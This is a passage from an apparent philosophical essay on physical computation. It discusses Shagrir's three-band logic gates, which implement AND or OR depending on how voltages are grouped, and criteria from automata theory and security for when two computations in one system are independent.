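| middle, high | middle | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| high, low | middle | 1, 0 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| high, middle | middle | 1, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| high, high | high | 1, 1 → 1 | 1, 1 → 1 |

The strict column matches the truth table for AND in every row, and the lenient column matches the one for OR. P would respond this way to any pair of inputs, including pairs it never receives, so Chalmers's strong conditionals hold under both groupings. Neither grouping needs a long "or" list. Both engineers measure the same voltages on the same wires at the same moment and differ only in where they put the boundary between 0 and 1.

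### From single gates to large machines

A row of four P gates, each passing its output to the next, performs four ANDs under the strict grouping and four ORs under the lenient one. Nobody can read the row as AND, OR, AND, OR, because that would mean changing the grouping from one gate to the next. Shagrir accepts this restriction and gets the alternating pattern using another gate, S, whose output falls in the lower of its two input bands, or in the same band if they match. S is an AND gate under both groupings, but its inputs and output can have different values under each. If both inputs and the output are at 3 volts, in the middle band, the strict grouping gives 0 AND 0 = 0, while the lenient grouping gives 1 AND 1 = 1.

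The row S-P-S-P therefore performs AND four times under the strict grouping, and AND, OR, AND, OR under the lenient one. Suppose that the first S receives low and high, and that the new inputs to the three later gates are high, high and low:

| Gate | Inputs | Output | Strict grouping | Lenient grouping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | low, high | low | 0 AND 1 = 0 | 0 AND 1 = 0 |
| P | low, high | middle | 0 AND 1 = 0 | 0 OR 1 = 1 |
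| S | middle, high | middle | 0 AND 1 = 0 | 1 AND 1 = 1 |
| P | middle, low | middle | 0 AND 0 = 0 | 1 OR 0 = 1 |

The final output is 0 for one engineer and 1 for the other, and both are right at every step.

An engineer can group the voltages in a memory in the same way, so the method extends to automata with memory. The two resulting machines have the same number of gates and the same amount of memory, unlike the counter and its even-or-odd description, where one automaton was smaller than the other. Shagrir also argues that describing a machine by its gates is equivalent to describing it by its total states, as Chalmers does, so these machines should count as combinatorial-state automata too.

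### Which pairs of gates are possible

Shagrir suggests that a system could implement one complex automaton together with perhaps any other of the same size. But the voltages put a limit on this. A wire above 5 volts is also above 2.5 volts, so whenever a wire is 1 under the strict grouping, it is 1 under the lenient grouping as well. Write a and a′ for the strict values of the two inputs, and o and o′ for their lenient values. Then a ≤ o and a′ ≤ o′. The output is a wire too, so the same rule applies to it. If the gate computes g under the strict grouping and h under the lenient one, then

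g(a, a′) ≤ h(o, o′) whenever a ≤ o and a′ ≤ o′.

Any pair that meets this condition is also possible in principle. For each of the nine pairs of input bands, g and h require the output to be 0 and 0 (the low band), 0 and 1 (the middle band), or 1 and 1 (the high band). The condition excludes only 1 and 0, which would need a voltage both above 5 and below 2.5. P meets the condition because whenever AND gives 1, both strict values are 1, so both lenient values are also 1 and OR gives 1.

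Engineers who filter noise out of signals work with a similar constraint. Lin's *Optimal nonlinear filtering under the mean absolute error criterion* describes a class of filters that split a signal at several thresholds and process each level separately, subject to a consistency condition called the stacking property.

Gate Q, another of Shagrir's examples, breaks the rule. Its output is high if exactly one input is high, low if both are high, and in the middle band otherwise. Under the strict grouping this is XOR, which gives 1 when exactly one input is 1. Under the lenient grouping Q has no truth table, because inputs of 1 and 1 can give either output. They give 0 when both inputs are high, but 1 when both are in the middle band, for example at 3 volts, or when one is in the middle band and the other is high. Shagrir states that Q is NAND under this grouping, but NAND gives 0 if and only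 if both inputs are 1.

No redesign of Q could make it compute XOR under the strict grouping and NAND under the lenient one. If one input is in the middle band and the other is in the high band, the strict values are 0 and 1, so XOR requires an output above 5 volts. But the lenient values are both 1, so NAND requires the same output to be below 2.5 volts. Swapping the two functions also fails. When both inputs are low, NAND requires a high output under the strict grouping, while XOR requires a low one under the lenient grouping.

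Most other pairs fail too. Ten two-input truth tables depend on both inputs, so there are 100 ways to choose one for the strict grouping and one for the lenient grouping. Only 11 meet the condition, including AND paired with itself and OR paired with itself. None of the 11 includes NAND, because it can only be paired with a gate whose output never changes.

The mistake about Q does not affect P or S. One device can satisfy two truth tables, and a large machine made of such devices can satisfy two large ones, but the two tables cannot be chosen freely. The simplest case is an inverter, which turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0. No three-band gate can be an inverter under both groupings, because an input of 3 volts is 0 under the strict grouping, which requires an output above 5 volts, and 1 under the lenient grouping, which requires an output below 2.5 volts.

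This is a serious restriction, because a general-purpose computer must be able to invert signals, which AND and OR gates alone can't do. Alan Turing showed in 1948 that NAND gates alone are enough to build a universal machine with limited storage, but with three-band versions of those gates, a second grouping would compute nothing interesting. A designer could instead use XOR, which inverts a signal when its other input is fixed at 1. Any computation can then run under the strict grouping, but each gate that acts as XOR there must act as either OR or a constant under the lenient grouping.

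A fourth band removes the restriction. Suppose the bands are 0 to 2.5, 2.5 to 5, 5 to 7.5 and 7.5 to 10 volts. One engineer counts everything above 5 volts as 1, and the other counts the second and fourth bands as 1. Every wire can now carry all four combinations of values, so every pair of truth tables is possible, including XOR and NAND. But the second engineer's 1 now means "2.5 to 5 volts or 7.5 to 10 volts". Shagrir agreed with Godfrey-Smith that the physical conditions in one group should be similar, but replied that the three-band gates don't depend on groups joined by "or". The four-band gates do depend on such groups, so anyone who uses them needs a different defence.

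### Regrouping and relabelling

P is AND or OR depending on how we group its voltages. A much simpler way to turn AND into OR is to change which voltage band stands for "true". In *The Indeterminacy of Computation*, Fresco, Copeland and Wolf describe an ordinary gate with only two bands, 0.2 to 0.7 volts and 1.0 to 1.5 volts, whose output is in the upper band only if both inputs are. If the upper band stands for "true", the gate is AND. If the lower band does, the output is true when at least one input is true, so the gate is OR. They report that Ralph Slutz, an electronic engineer, gave essentially the same example in about 1950.

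Papayannopoulos, Fresco and Shagrir, in *On Two Different Kinds of Computational Indeterminacy*, argue that philosophers have often treated these two cases as one. They call it functional indeterminacy when a system's physical states can be grouped in more than one way, and interpretative indeterminacy when the groups stay the same and only their meanings change. Their main example is a three-band gate whose output is high if exactly one input is high, low if both inputs are low, and in the middle band otherwise. Under the strict grouping it is XOR, and under the lenient grouping it is OR. This pair meets the nested-threshold condition, and OR is the only partner XOR can have apart from a constant. Swapping "true" and "false" under the lenient grouping turns OR into AND. The difference between XOR and OR, however, comes from the grouping, since no swap of labels turns XOR into OR.

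Relabelling also works for arithmetic. A slide rule adds two lengths, but its markings are logarithmic, so the user reads off a product. For example, the lengths 1 and 2 add up to 3. If a length of x stands for 2ˣ, the same movement multiplies 2 by 4 to give 8.

Regrouping matters more than relabelling when counting computations. If an automaton is only a pattern of states and transitions, as Chalmers holds, swapping the labels gives the same automaton with its states renamed. But the strict and lenient groupings of P divide the physical conditions differently: 3 volts belongs with 1 volt in one and with 8 volts in the other. Philosophers disagree about whether relabelling changes what a system computes, and they also disagree about regrouping. Shagrir holds that P implements all of these structures but typically computes only one, and that the content of its states determines which one.

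Relabelling also gives a device a second truth table, unless its function stays the same when we exchange 0 and 1 throughout, as inversion does. According to a formula from Fresco and colleagues, such functions make up one in four of all two-input truth tables and one in 65,536 of all five-input ones. Regrouping works only if the device responds differently to physical conditions that one of the groupings treats as the same. An ordinary two-band gate has no middle band, so moving the line between 0 and 1 within the gap doesn't change its truth table.

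### The multiple-computations theorem

Hemmo and Shenker (2019), in *The physics of implementing logic*, use P to illustrate what they call the multiple-computations theorem. They distinguish it from Putnam's claim that every system implements every automaton. In their modest version, some systems that meet the requirements for implementing a computation implement more than one during the same physical process. The nine rows for P establish this for anyone who accepts that P implements AND.

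Hemmo and Shenker's later paper, *The Multiple-Computations Theorem and the Physics of Singling Out a Computation* (2022), derives the result from statistical mechanics, which relates the behaviour of large systems to that of their particles. A microstate is a system's complete physical condition. A macrostate is a set of microstates that share a property, such as volume. There are infinitely many ways to divide microstates into macrostates, and the laws that govern the microstates don't favour any of them. On this view, a computation consists of the system's behaviour together with an assignment of 0 and 1 to some of its macrostates. Dividing the same microstates differently may yield a different computation.

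This explains well why physics alone doesn't determine whether to use the strict or the lenient grouping. It is less convincing as proof that systems satisfy demanding conditions on implementation for two computations at once. Hemmo and Shenker adopt the simple mapping account as a working hypothesis. They also hypothesize that some sufficiently complex systems implement more than one computation on any of the usual accounts, and for that they rely on examples like Shagrir's.

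The 2019 paper also applies the theorem to Landauer's principle in physics, under which an operation whose input can't be recovered from its output must increase entropy by at least k log 2 for each bit lost, where k is Boltzmann's constant. Hemmo and Shenker describe a device with two inputs and two outputs. Each output is in the middle band if the corresponding input is low, and low otherwise. Under the lenient grouping, the device inverts both bits without losing information. Under the strict grouping, both outputs are always 0, so the inputs can't be recovered. The nested-threshold condition allows this pairing of an inverter with a constant. They argue that Landauer's principle therefore gives conflicting answers about whether the process must produce heat. But each answer is only a minimum, so a process that produces enough heat satisfies both. They consider amending the principle along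 these lines, for example by adding up the minimums for every irreversible computation the system implements, but that sum could be enormous because there may be no limit to the number of computations.

### A neuron that adds and multiplies

Fresco and colleagues think brains might use the second computation, which most authors treat as a problem to eliminate. Their example is the lobula giant movement detector, a locust neuron that responds to objects on a collision course with the animal. Its firing rate rises as the object approaches and peaks a fixed delay after the object's image reaches a certain angular size on the retina. The peak usually triggers an escape.

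The neuroscientist Fabrizio Gabbiani and colleagues spent more than 20 years studying this neuron. They considered whether it adds or multiplies two signals, one related to how large the object appears and one to how fast its image is growing. Addition couldn't reproduce the firing rates they recorded. They proposed that the neuron multiplies the way a slide rule does. Its input branches compress the signals roughly logarithmically, the signals add where the branches meet, and the part of the neuron that starts the electrical spikes approximately reverses the logarithm. The match with a slide rule is imperfect because only the speed signal goes through a logarithm, while the size signal goes through an S-shaped curve.

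Fresco and colleagues focus on the place where the branches meet, which they call the merge zone. On its own, the merge zone both adds and multiplies, because nothing inside it determines whether its inputs are logarithms. The parts before and after it use the multiplication. Fresco and colleagues suggest that the locust might use the same zone for simple addition in another visual task, such as responding to an object that is moving away. They also propose a more general claim, the Massive Multiple Specifiability Hypothesis, that brains reuse many of their structures in this way. They call it speculative and offer no evidence for it.

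The locust is an example of relabelling, so it gives little support to the idea of two computations running at once. The merge zone does the same thing to its voltages under either description, just as one adding circuit can be used in two different calculators. The hypothesis also allows for surrounding structures that use two computations at the same time. A three-band gate would make this possible through regrouping. If one detector connected to P's output responded above 2.5 volts and another above 5 volts, the first would act on the OR of the inputs while the second acted on the AND.

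### Two minds in one brain

Shagrir developed these gates as an argument against Chalmers's computational sufficiency thesis. Suppose the thesis is true, and an automaton sufficient for a mind is built from three-band gates chosen so that the lenient grouping yields a different automaton that is also sufficient for a mind. The resulting brain would have two minds, and both would belong to the whole brain, unlike two programs that use different parts of a computer. The gates revive the worry about Putnam's theorem that one brain would have too many minds, but not the worry that rocks would have minds, because the gates are special devices that somebody would have to build.

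In a variation on this, the system implements the same automaton twice. Shagrir imagines a brain made of gates like S, which have the same truth table under both groupings but can be in a different state under each. One mind might then see an entirely red wall while the other sees an entirely blue one. Neither mind would have a contradictory experience, and neither would have to be aware of the other.

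Shagrir says there is no proof that such brains are possible, partly because nobody knows which automata are sufficient for a mind. The nested-threshold condition adds to the doubt, because a gate can have the same truth table under both groupings only if raising an input never changes the output from 1 to 0. A machine made only of such gates can't invert anything, and it seems unlikely that a mind could do without inversion. So the three-band method almost certainly can't produce the red and blue minds. The condition doesn't rule out two different minds, but Shagrir would have to find two automata that fit together at every gate, or use four bands and accept groups joined by "or".

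In *Can a Brain Possess Two Minds?* (2012), Shagrir argues that a brain with two minds would raise three problems for the sufficiency thesis. The first concerns knowledge. If the body's muscles respond to voltages as the strict grouping divides them, the mind that belongs to the lenient grouping is deluded about what is going on, and its states don't affect what the body does. I would then need some reason to think that my mind is not the deluded one. The second problem is for the view that the mental supervenes on the physical, which is that there can be no mental difference without a physical one. The gates don't seem to violate this, because fixing every voltage fixes the states of both minds. In his companion paper on implementation, Shagrir more cautiously describes the problem as a threat to the idea that minds depend on the physical, which is a stronger relation than supervenience.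 The third problem is for the computational science of the mind. Chalmers wants the thesis to provide its foundations, but a scientist who explains someone's behaviour by the automaton in their brain needs to know which automaton to cite.

Chalmers accepts that one system could have two minds, but in the paper that sets out the sufficiency thesis, he also suggests reducing the number of candidates by restricting how physical inputs and outputs map onto those of the automaton. For example, if an arm moves whenever it receives more than 2.5 volts, the lenient grouping matches the arm's behaviour and the strict grouping doesn't. Shagrir replies that another arm might move slightly at 3 volts and vigorously at 8, so we could group its movements in two ways as well. Specifying the outputs physically would avoid this, but then a robot with metal arms could never implement the same computation as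 a human being.

One could also say that a mind belongs only to the most detailed automaton in the system. Shagrir concedes that P is fundamentally a single gate with three values, and that AND and OR both follow from its nine rows. But he rejects the proposal as ad hoc, because it implies that a person would not have a mind if some of their neurons turned out to have three stable states instead of two. This is a strong objection to a rule about minds, but it doesn't settle how many computations P performs. The two groupings of P are not independent in the way Chalmers's two AI programs are, because no wire can be 1 under the strict grouping and 0 under the lenient one.

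## When two computations in one system are independent

Chalmers describes his future computer with two AI programs as one system that implements "two independent automata". Shagrir also calls automata built from three-band gates "independent", but neither defines the word. It must mean more than "two", because a counter and an automaton that tracks only whether the count is even or odd are also two automata in one system, and nobody thinks of them as separate processes.

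In ordinary use, two processes are independent if any state of one can occur with any state of the other and neither affects the other. Algebra and automata theory have exact versions of both conditions. Neither philosopher uses this mathematics, but it is standard and fits their question well.

### Groupings that overlap completely

A congruence is a grouping of a system's states in which the current group and the input determine the next group. In the four-state counter, grouping the states into even and odd is a congruence, but grouping them into low and high isn't. We can treat the groups of a congruence as the states of a smaller automaton.

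Two computations in one system, each corresponding to a congruence, are independent if each congruence has more than one group and every group of one shares at least one state with every group of the other. These shared states allow every combination of the two computations' states to occur. Neither computation affects the other, because a congruence makes the next state of each depend only on its own present state and the input. Requiring more than one group excludes the one-state automaton, which every system implements and which would otherwise be independent of every computation.

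The counter and its even-or-odd description fail this test. The counter's state 2 lies entirely within the group "even", so the system can't be in state 2 and "odd" at the same time.

Two separate computers in a room pass it. Together they form what algebraists call a direct product. Its states are all the pairs (a, b) of a state of one machine and a state of the other, and each entry in the pair changes by its own machine's rules. Burris and Sankappanavar (1981), in *A Course in Universal Algebra*, prove that the reverse also holds. If two congruences overlap completely, and no two states of the system belong to the same group under both, then the system is a direct product of the two smaller systems, apart from the names of the states. To see why, write [s]₁ and [s]₂ for the groups that contain state s under each congruence, and relabel every state by the rule

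s → ([s]₁, [s]₂).

No two states get the same label, because no two share both groups. Every possible label belongs to some state, because every group in one grouping shares at least one state with every group in the other. The next value of each half of the label depends only on that half's current value and the input, because both groupings are congruences.

A real computer has many states that fall in the same group under both computations, such as states that differ only in the temperature of its case. This doesn't affect independence, because merging all the states that neither computation distinguishes leaves a direct product.

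### The Hartmanis-Stearns theorem

In a subdirect product, the two congruences together still distinguish all the states, and each smaller automaton still goes through all its states, but some combinations of those states may be missing. If so, the system is only part of the direct product.

The difference matters for the best-known theorem on splitting machines, which comes from work by the computer scientists Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns in the 1960s. In a parallel decomposition, two smaller machines receive the same inputs and together reproduce the behaviour of the original. Mason and Krishnan state the theorem in *Decomposition of Timed Automata*: an automaton has a non-trivial parallel decomposition if and only if it has two non-trivial congruences such that no group of one shares more than one state with any group of the other. A congruence is non-trivial if it neither puts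 all the states in one group nor gives every state its own group.

This theorem isn't enough to establish independence because it doesn't require complete overlap, so the two smaller machines may have combinations of states that the original never enters. An engineer building the machine from parts can accept unused combinations, but we need to know about them to find out whether two computations constrain each other. *Decompositions of Finite Automata* (Yoeli, 1963) treats the two cases separately. One theorem concerns smaller machines that merely cover the original. For an exact direct product, Yoeli also requires the product of the numbers of groups to equal the number of states.

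Few machines meet these conditions by chance. Of the 4⁴ = 256 possible automata with four states and no input, only 32 split into two independent two-state automata. With a two-valued input, 640 out of 65,536 do, about one in a hundred. *Methods based on decomposition and partitioning of FSMs*, an overview of design methods for finite-state machines, similarly reports that non-trivial decompositions are rare in industrial machines and laborious to find by classical methods. *Closed Partition Lattice and Machine Decomposition* (2002) presents efficient algorithms for finding them. We can therefore check whether a machine splits if we have its full transition table.

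### Three bands and four

The three-band gate P performs AND under the strict grouping of its voltages and OR under the lenient one. To make it a small automaton, suppose that a wire stores a voltage, and that at each step P combines this voltage with an incoming signal and stores the result. Call the wire's strict value its AND-bit and its lenient value its OR-bit. Both groupings are congruences, but they don't overlap completely:

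| | OR-bit is 0 | OR-bit is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| AND-bit is 0 | low band | middle band |
| AND-bit is 1 | no band | high band |

The two computations aren't independent, because one combination is missing. No design with three bands could make them independent, since the number of states in a direct product is the product of two smaller numbers, and three is prime. But the wire is a subdirect product, so it has a parallel decomposition in Hartmanis and Stearns's sense. An engineer could replace it with one two-state memory for AND and another for OR, and the pair would never enter one of its four combinations.

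A larger machine is missing a larger share of the combinations. With n wires, there are 4ⁿ ways to pair a strict state of the whole machine with a lenient one, and the voltages allow only 3ⁿ of them. With 100 wires, they allow fewer than one in a trillion. Shagrir cites Chalmers's remark about two AI programs as Chalmers's answer to the possibility of two minds in a brain made of such gates. But someone could accept two minds for the programs and reject them for the gates, because only the programs can be in every combination of states.

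A fourth band, as we saw, makes all four combinations possible. Number the 2.5-volt bands from 0 to 3, so that the AND-bit is 1 in bands 2 and 3, and the OR-bit is 1 in bands 1 and 3. Build a gate that applies AND to the AND-bits of its inputs and OR to their OR-bits. Its output is then:

| | Input in band 0 | Input in band 1 | Input in band 2 | Input in band 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Other input in band 0** | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
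| **Other input in band 1** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Other input in band 2** | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| **Other input in band 3** | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

Suppose one input is in band 0 and the other in band 2, so the output is in band 0. If we raise the lower input by 5 volts, the output moves to band 2, which changes its AND-bit but not its OR-bit. If we instead raise it by only 2.5 volts, the output moves to band 1, which changes its OR-bit but not its AND-bit. We can change either computation without changing the other, although they use the same wires and no part of the gate belongs to only one of them.

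Under Chalmers's rule about separate regions, this gate would not implement a two-component automaton. He required separate regions so that each component's value could vary independently of the others, but he allowed that a weaker condition might be enough. Complete overlap is a natural candidate for that condition, and the four-band gate shows that it doesn't require separate regions.

The group of voltages for an OR-bit of 1 is still awkward, since it joins two bands with a gap between them. But we have some reason to accept it, because bands 1 and 3 lead to outputs with the same OR-bit whatever the other input is. Most unnatural groups would fail this test. For example, bands 0 and 3 can't form a group for this gate, because if the other input is in band 0, they lead to outputs in bands 0 and 1, which would belong to different groups.

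The four bands form a group if the gate applies XOR to both bits instead. The computation that groups band 0 with 3 and band 1 with 2 is then also XOR. The wire now has three computations. Any two of them are independent, but the three together are not, because the states of any two determine the state of the third. This group is called the Klein four-group, and *Direct and subdirect products of groups, semigroups and algebras* (Clayton, 2020) uses it as an example of a group that splits into two groups of two elements. There are three such splits, so the criterion can show that a system has room for two independent computations without identifying which two.

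### Rings of states

The simplest systems without input are rings, which go through a fixed series of states and start again. The six-position wheel is a ring of six, and its two remainders go through a cycle of two and a cycle of three:

| Position | Remainder on division by 2 | Remainder on division by 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 2 |

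All six combinations occur once, so the wheel is the direct product of a two-cycle and a three-cycle.

A ring of four states doesn't split into two two-cycles. A split would need two congruences that each divide the states into two pairs, and of the three ways to do that, only the division into even and odd is a congruence. The timing also rules this out, because two two-cycles running side by side both return to their starting states after two steps, while a ring of four takes four. In general, a ring of n states splits into two smaller rings exactly when n is the product of two numbers greater than 1 that have no common factor greater than 1. Rings of 6, 10 and 12 split, but rings of 4, 8 and 9 don't.

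The wheel passes, though many people will find this odd, since we would hardly say that a turning wheel was doing two things. The usual objections don't apply, because the two cycles are not nested, nobody chose the groupings after the event, and we can intervene on one cycle without changing the other. Turning the wheel by three places changes the remainder on division by 2 but preserves the remainder on division by 3, and turning it by two places does the opposite. Any reason to deny that the wheel runs two computations must come from something other than its states.

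### Influence and inputs

Every combination of states can occur even when one computation controls another. In binary, the positions of the four-state ring are 00, 01, 10 and 11. The right-hand digit flips at every step, while the left-hand digit flips only when the right-hand digit is 1. All four combinations of digits occur, but the left-hand digit doesn't give a congruence, because how it changes depends on the right-hand digit. Yoeli calls this arrangement a cascade product, and proves that a single congruence is enough to build a cascade that covers a machine. Most people would probably describe the two digits as parts of one counter.

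Computer security has a precise definition of the missing condition. In *Security Policies and Security Models*, Goguen and Meseguer (1982) consider a computer with several users giving it commands. One group of users doesn't interfere with another if, for every possible sequence of commands, the second group sees exactly what it would have seen with all of the first group's commands deleted. For example, suppose a file doesn't exist at the start, and commands to create, change or delete it don't interfere with a certain user. The computer must then always report to that user that the file doesn't exist, whatever anyone else has done. SRI, where Goguen and Meseguer worked, describes the idea in terms of security domains, with no action in one domain able to influence later outputs to another.

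Non-interference is a good model for independence because it covers every possible sequence of commands, not only those actually given. But it applies in one direction, and independence requires it in both. In a system for handling secrets, for example, a public program may be allowed to affect a secret one but not the reverse. Non-interference also concerns only what users see, whereas for independence we would have to change the internal state of one computation directly and check that the other continues as before.

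This check has to concern computational states, because one computation nearly always has some physical influence on the other. With virtual memory, for example, one program's need for space may change where another program's data are stored, but this doesn't disturb the second program's computation if every variable keeps its value.

So far, both computations have received the same inputs. In *On the Decomposition of Asynchronous Systems*, Keller (1972) studies a stricter kind of decomposition, in which each input affects only one of the two machines. Keller proves that a system decomposes in this way if and only if an input to one machine never changes whether an input to the other is available, and the order of two such inputs doesn't affect the result. The wheel can meet these conditions if we give it two buttons, one that turns it by three places and affects only the two-cycle, and one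 that turns it by four and affects only the three-cycle.

Keller's conditions aren't enough for our purpose, though. If both buttons turned the wheel by one place, their order still wouldn't matter, but each press would change both remainders. Keller's construction would split this wheel into two machines with one state each, so we must also require each computation to have more than one state.

Requiring independent computations to have separate inputs seems too strict. Two people reading the same newspaper have two minds, and two programs that receive pictures from the same camera are still two programs. Separate inputs are more useful as evidence, since we learn little about whether one computation can change without the other if we always change both at once.

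Faults also give evidence about independence. Bacon extended Hartmanis's theory to machines that behave partly at random. For two components of such a machine to be independent, their next states must be statistically independent, given their present states and the input. Suppose our wheel sticks one time in ten, so that each remainder advances 90 per cent of the time. If the two cycles were independent, both would advance together 81 per cent of the time. Instead, they do so 90 per cent of the time, because each turn of the wheel advances both. A single fault can also affect both bits in the four-band wire, since a small disturbance near 5 volts can move the wire from band 1 to band 2, which flips both bits at once.

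The best explanation of why the wheel looks like one process seems to be that its failures don't split into two parts, even though its ideal behaviour does. Two programs on one computer are an intermediate case, since an ordinary bug stops only one and a power cut stops both. People who care about what a system does when everything works may therefore count two computations in the wheel, while people who care about its physical mechanism may count one.

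### Taking turns on one processor

Two programs that share a processor, the clearest everyday example of two computations, fail the criterion if we apply it at every step. Suppose program A cycles through two states, program B cycles through three, and they take turns. The computer has 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 states, because it must also keep track of whose turn it is. Grouping these states by A's state alone doesn't give a congruence, because A advances only on its own turns. If we include the turn, A has four groups and B has six, which makes 24 combinations. Only 12 of them can occur, because the turn must be the same in both groupings.

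The solution is to look at the computer only once per round, say whenever it is A's turn. Six states remain, each program advances once between looks, and all six combinations of A and B occur. So the two programs are independent over whole rounds but not from step to step. This is a reasonable description, but it makes independence depend on the choice of time step as well as the choice of groups.

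Real computers don't alternate so strictly. If a program has to wait for something, the operating system gives its turn to another, so a busy program can slow another one down. Whether this counts as influence depends on what the slowed program is computing. A spelling checker still finds the same mistakes when it runs more slowly, but a music player that runs too slowly plays the music incorrectly.

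Rushby (1982), in *Proof of Separability*, turns this idea into a method for verifying secure systems. To show that users of a shared computer are isolated, one proves that no user could distinguish the computer's behaviour from that of a machine reserved for them alone. Such proofs are now possible for real software. *seL4* presents a machine-checked proof of information-flow security for a microkernel, the small core of an operating system. The proof covers the kernel's 8,830 lines of C code and describes how to configure it to keep programs isolated. It assumes, among other things, that the hardware and the compiler work correctly, so it doesn't rule out influence through a processor fault.

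By this standard, Chalmers's two AI programs could well be independent. If they began to exchange messages, they would no longer be independent, but there would still be two of them, just as two people in conversation have two minds. So independence is a good reason to count two computations, but its absence isn't enough to show that there is only one.

### Choosing the states

All of this assumes that we know which states the system has and how it moves between them, which isn't obvious even in simple cases. Imagine two lamps with separate batteries, both of which switch on and off every second. If somebody starts them together, they will always be both on or both off. If we listed only the states they reach, we would find two, and the lamps would look like a single two-state device. Goguen and Meseguer note that in their systems, too, the states the machine can reach from its starting point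 needn't include every combination of its components' states. To see that the lamps are independent, we have to include the state in which one is on and the other off, which we could produce by restarting one of them. No such action would produce the missing combination in the three-band wire.

If the theorist is free to choose the states, the criterion excludes very little. Putnam's rock went through every combination of its two automata's states. Suppose we treat the rock's conditions that morning as its only states, and the order in which they occurred as its dynamics. Both groupings are then congruences, every group in one overlaps every group in the other, and the rock meets the criterion just as the wheel does. A theorist could do the same with the histories of a chess program and a word processor, if the run was long enough to include every combination of their states.

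Chalmers's strong conditionals block this, but they don't block his example of a clock and a dial. To find two independent two-cycles in such a system, we label the successive clock readings (0, 0), (1, 1), (0, 0) and so on if the dial is at 1, and (0, 1), (1, 0), (0, 1) and so on if it is at 2. Each half of the label then alternates reliably, and all four combinations can occur. We could equally describe the system as one two-cycle and one bit that never changes, which is closer to how most people would describe a clock and a dial. With more dial positions, the same method gives us any two automata without inputs, in every combination of their states.

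The criterion therefore can't replace the non-triviality conditions on mappings. It helps only once we have a reason to describe the system's states in a certain way, other than wanting to find two computations. We have such a reason for the four-band gate, because an engineer can specify the bands in advance, predict the output for all sixteen pairs of inputs, and then measure it.

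## Choosing between computations by content, function or purpose

An engineer can also specify the bands of the three-band gate P in advance. P then passes every test as an AND gate under the strict grouping and as an OR gate under the lenient one. Many philosophers still think P really computes at most one of these functions. They disagree about whether this depends on what P's voltages represent, what P is for, what it is connected to, or what somebody wants to know about it. These views also differ on how many computations P can perform at once.

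### What the voltages represent

On the semantic view, what a system computes depends partly on what its states represent. Shagrir (2022), in *The Nature of Physical Computation*, argues for this view from simultaneous implementation, in which one system satisfies the conditions for implementing two or more computations during the same process. The argument runs as follows:

1. A physical system may implement several automata at once.
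2. When we classify the system by what it computes, we may go by one of these automata in one context and by another in a different context.
3. Something must therefore determine which automaton counts in a given context.
4. What determines this is, at least in part, the content of the system's states.

P alone shows that a system may implement several automata. To show that the classification depends on context, Shagrir combines P with the three-band gate that is XOR under the strict grouping and OR under the lenient one. If both gates receive the same two inputs, the pair adds two binary digits under the strict grouping. XOR gives the last digit of the sum and AND gives the digit to carry, so 1 and 1 produce 10, which is two in binary. Under the lenient grouping, the pair is two OR gates. If you add with this machine and a friend adds with an ordinary two-band adder, we would say that the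 machines are doing the same computation, although only yours also implements the two ORs. If you later used yours for a task that needed the two ORs, we would no longer say that the machines are doing the same computation.

Something besides the voltages and the automata a machine implements has to determine which automaton counts. Implementing an adder can't be enough to make a machine count as an adder, because yours still implements one when we classify it by its ORs. The voltages alone don't determine it either, since they are the same under both groupings. Two machines can still both implement an adder without any further fact, just as a metal bar and a wooden bar can have the same temperature. Shagrir agrees that both machines implement an adder whatever anyone does with them.

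Shagrir proposes that content determines which function P computes. Suppose P is part of a fruit sensor. If the low band represents apples while the middle and high bands both represent oranges, P computes OR. If the low and middle bands represent apples and only the high band represents oranges, it computes AND. The particular contents don't matter. If the bands represented green and red instead of apples and oranges, P would compute the same function, because the same voltages would still share a content.

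These examples show that content can decide between AND and OR, but they don't show that only content can. They also don't cover devices whose states represent nothing. For those, Shagrir relies on a separate argument that computing systems always have content.

Shagrir expects that usually only one automaton will count, but doesn't rule out more. For P to compute AND and OR at once, the middle band would have to share one content with the low band and another with the high band. This could happen in an alarm where any output above 2.5 volts meant "smoke" and any output above 5 volts meant "fire". A middle voltage would mean "no fire", as a low one does, and "smoke", as a high one does. But we could equally say that the three bands mean "all clear", "smoke only" and "smoke and fire". Then no two bands share a content, and P is a three-valued gate. The semantic view therefore can't count P's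 computations without a way to count the contents of a voltage.

### A more basic computation

Several authors think that P computes the three-valued function given by its nine rows, rather than AND or OR. Shagrir discusses two versions of this reply. Joe Dewhurst identifies a computation with the physical mechanism, meaning its processing units, the voltages they handle and how these interact. Dimitri Coelho Mollo identifies it with a functional profile, which omits the specific voltages and specifies only how many kinds of state the device distinguishes and how it responds to each. It follows from either definition that P performs exactly one computation, and that AND and OR are only ways somebody could use it.

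Shagrir objects that this makes computational equivalence too hard to achieve. Suppose a factory makes sensors that all work by computing AND, and a few turn out to have a third voltage band. Most engineers would still treat the sensors as equivalent. Coelho Mollo accepts that they were never equivalent, on the grounds that a three-band device can do more. But then, whenever we find that a gate distinguishes two voltages we had grouped together, we must conclude that it was performing a different computation all along. Scientific explanations don't seem to work like this. Neuroscientists explain how the brain produces eye-position signals by saying that a network of neurons integrates eye-velocity signals, and they wouldn't withdraw the explanation if the neurons turned out to have more stable states than anyone had thought.

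Dewhurst admits that no two physical systems may ever be equivalent, and suggests that experts could pick out the properties relevant to what they are explaining. Shagrir answers that this doesn't help if the nine-row function is P's only computational property. If P also has AND as a computational property, experts can select it, but Shagrir argues that Dewhurst has then conceded that we may classify P by just one of the automata it implements.

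In *Mechanistic Computational Individuation without Biting the Bullet*, Fresco and Miłkowski try to preserve computational equivalence between devices without appealing to content. They treat two devices as equivalent if both have the same number of digits, the same number of processing units and the same relations between input and output digits. A gate with bands of 0.1–0.5 and 0.6–1.0 volts is then equivalent to one with bands of 0.11–0.5 and 0.61–1.0 volts, and a hydraulic gate can be equivalent to both.

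This deals with small physical differences, but Shagrir's sensors still count as different, because some have three digits and others two. AND also becomes hard to tell from OR. If the digits have no content, nothing inside a hydraulic gate determines whether its high pressure corresponds to high voltage or to low voltage, and swapping the two turns an AND gate into an OR gate. Fresco and Miłkowski say that the correspondence depends at least partly on how the surrounding system uses the gate, and accept that one device can serve as either.

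### The robust mapping account

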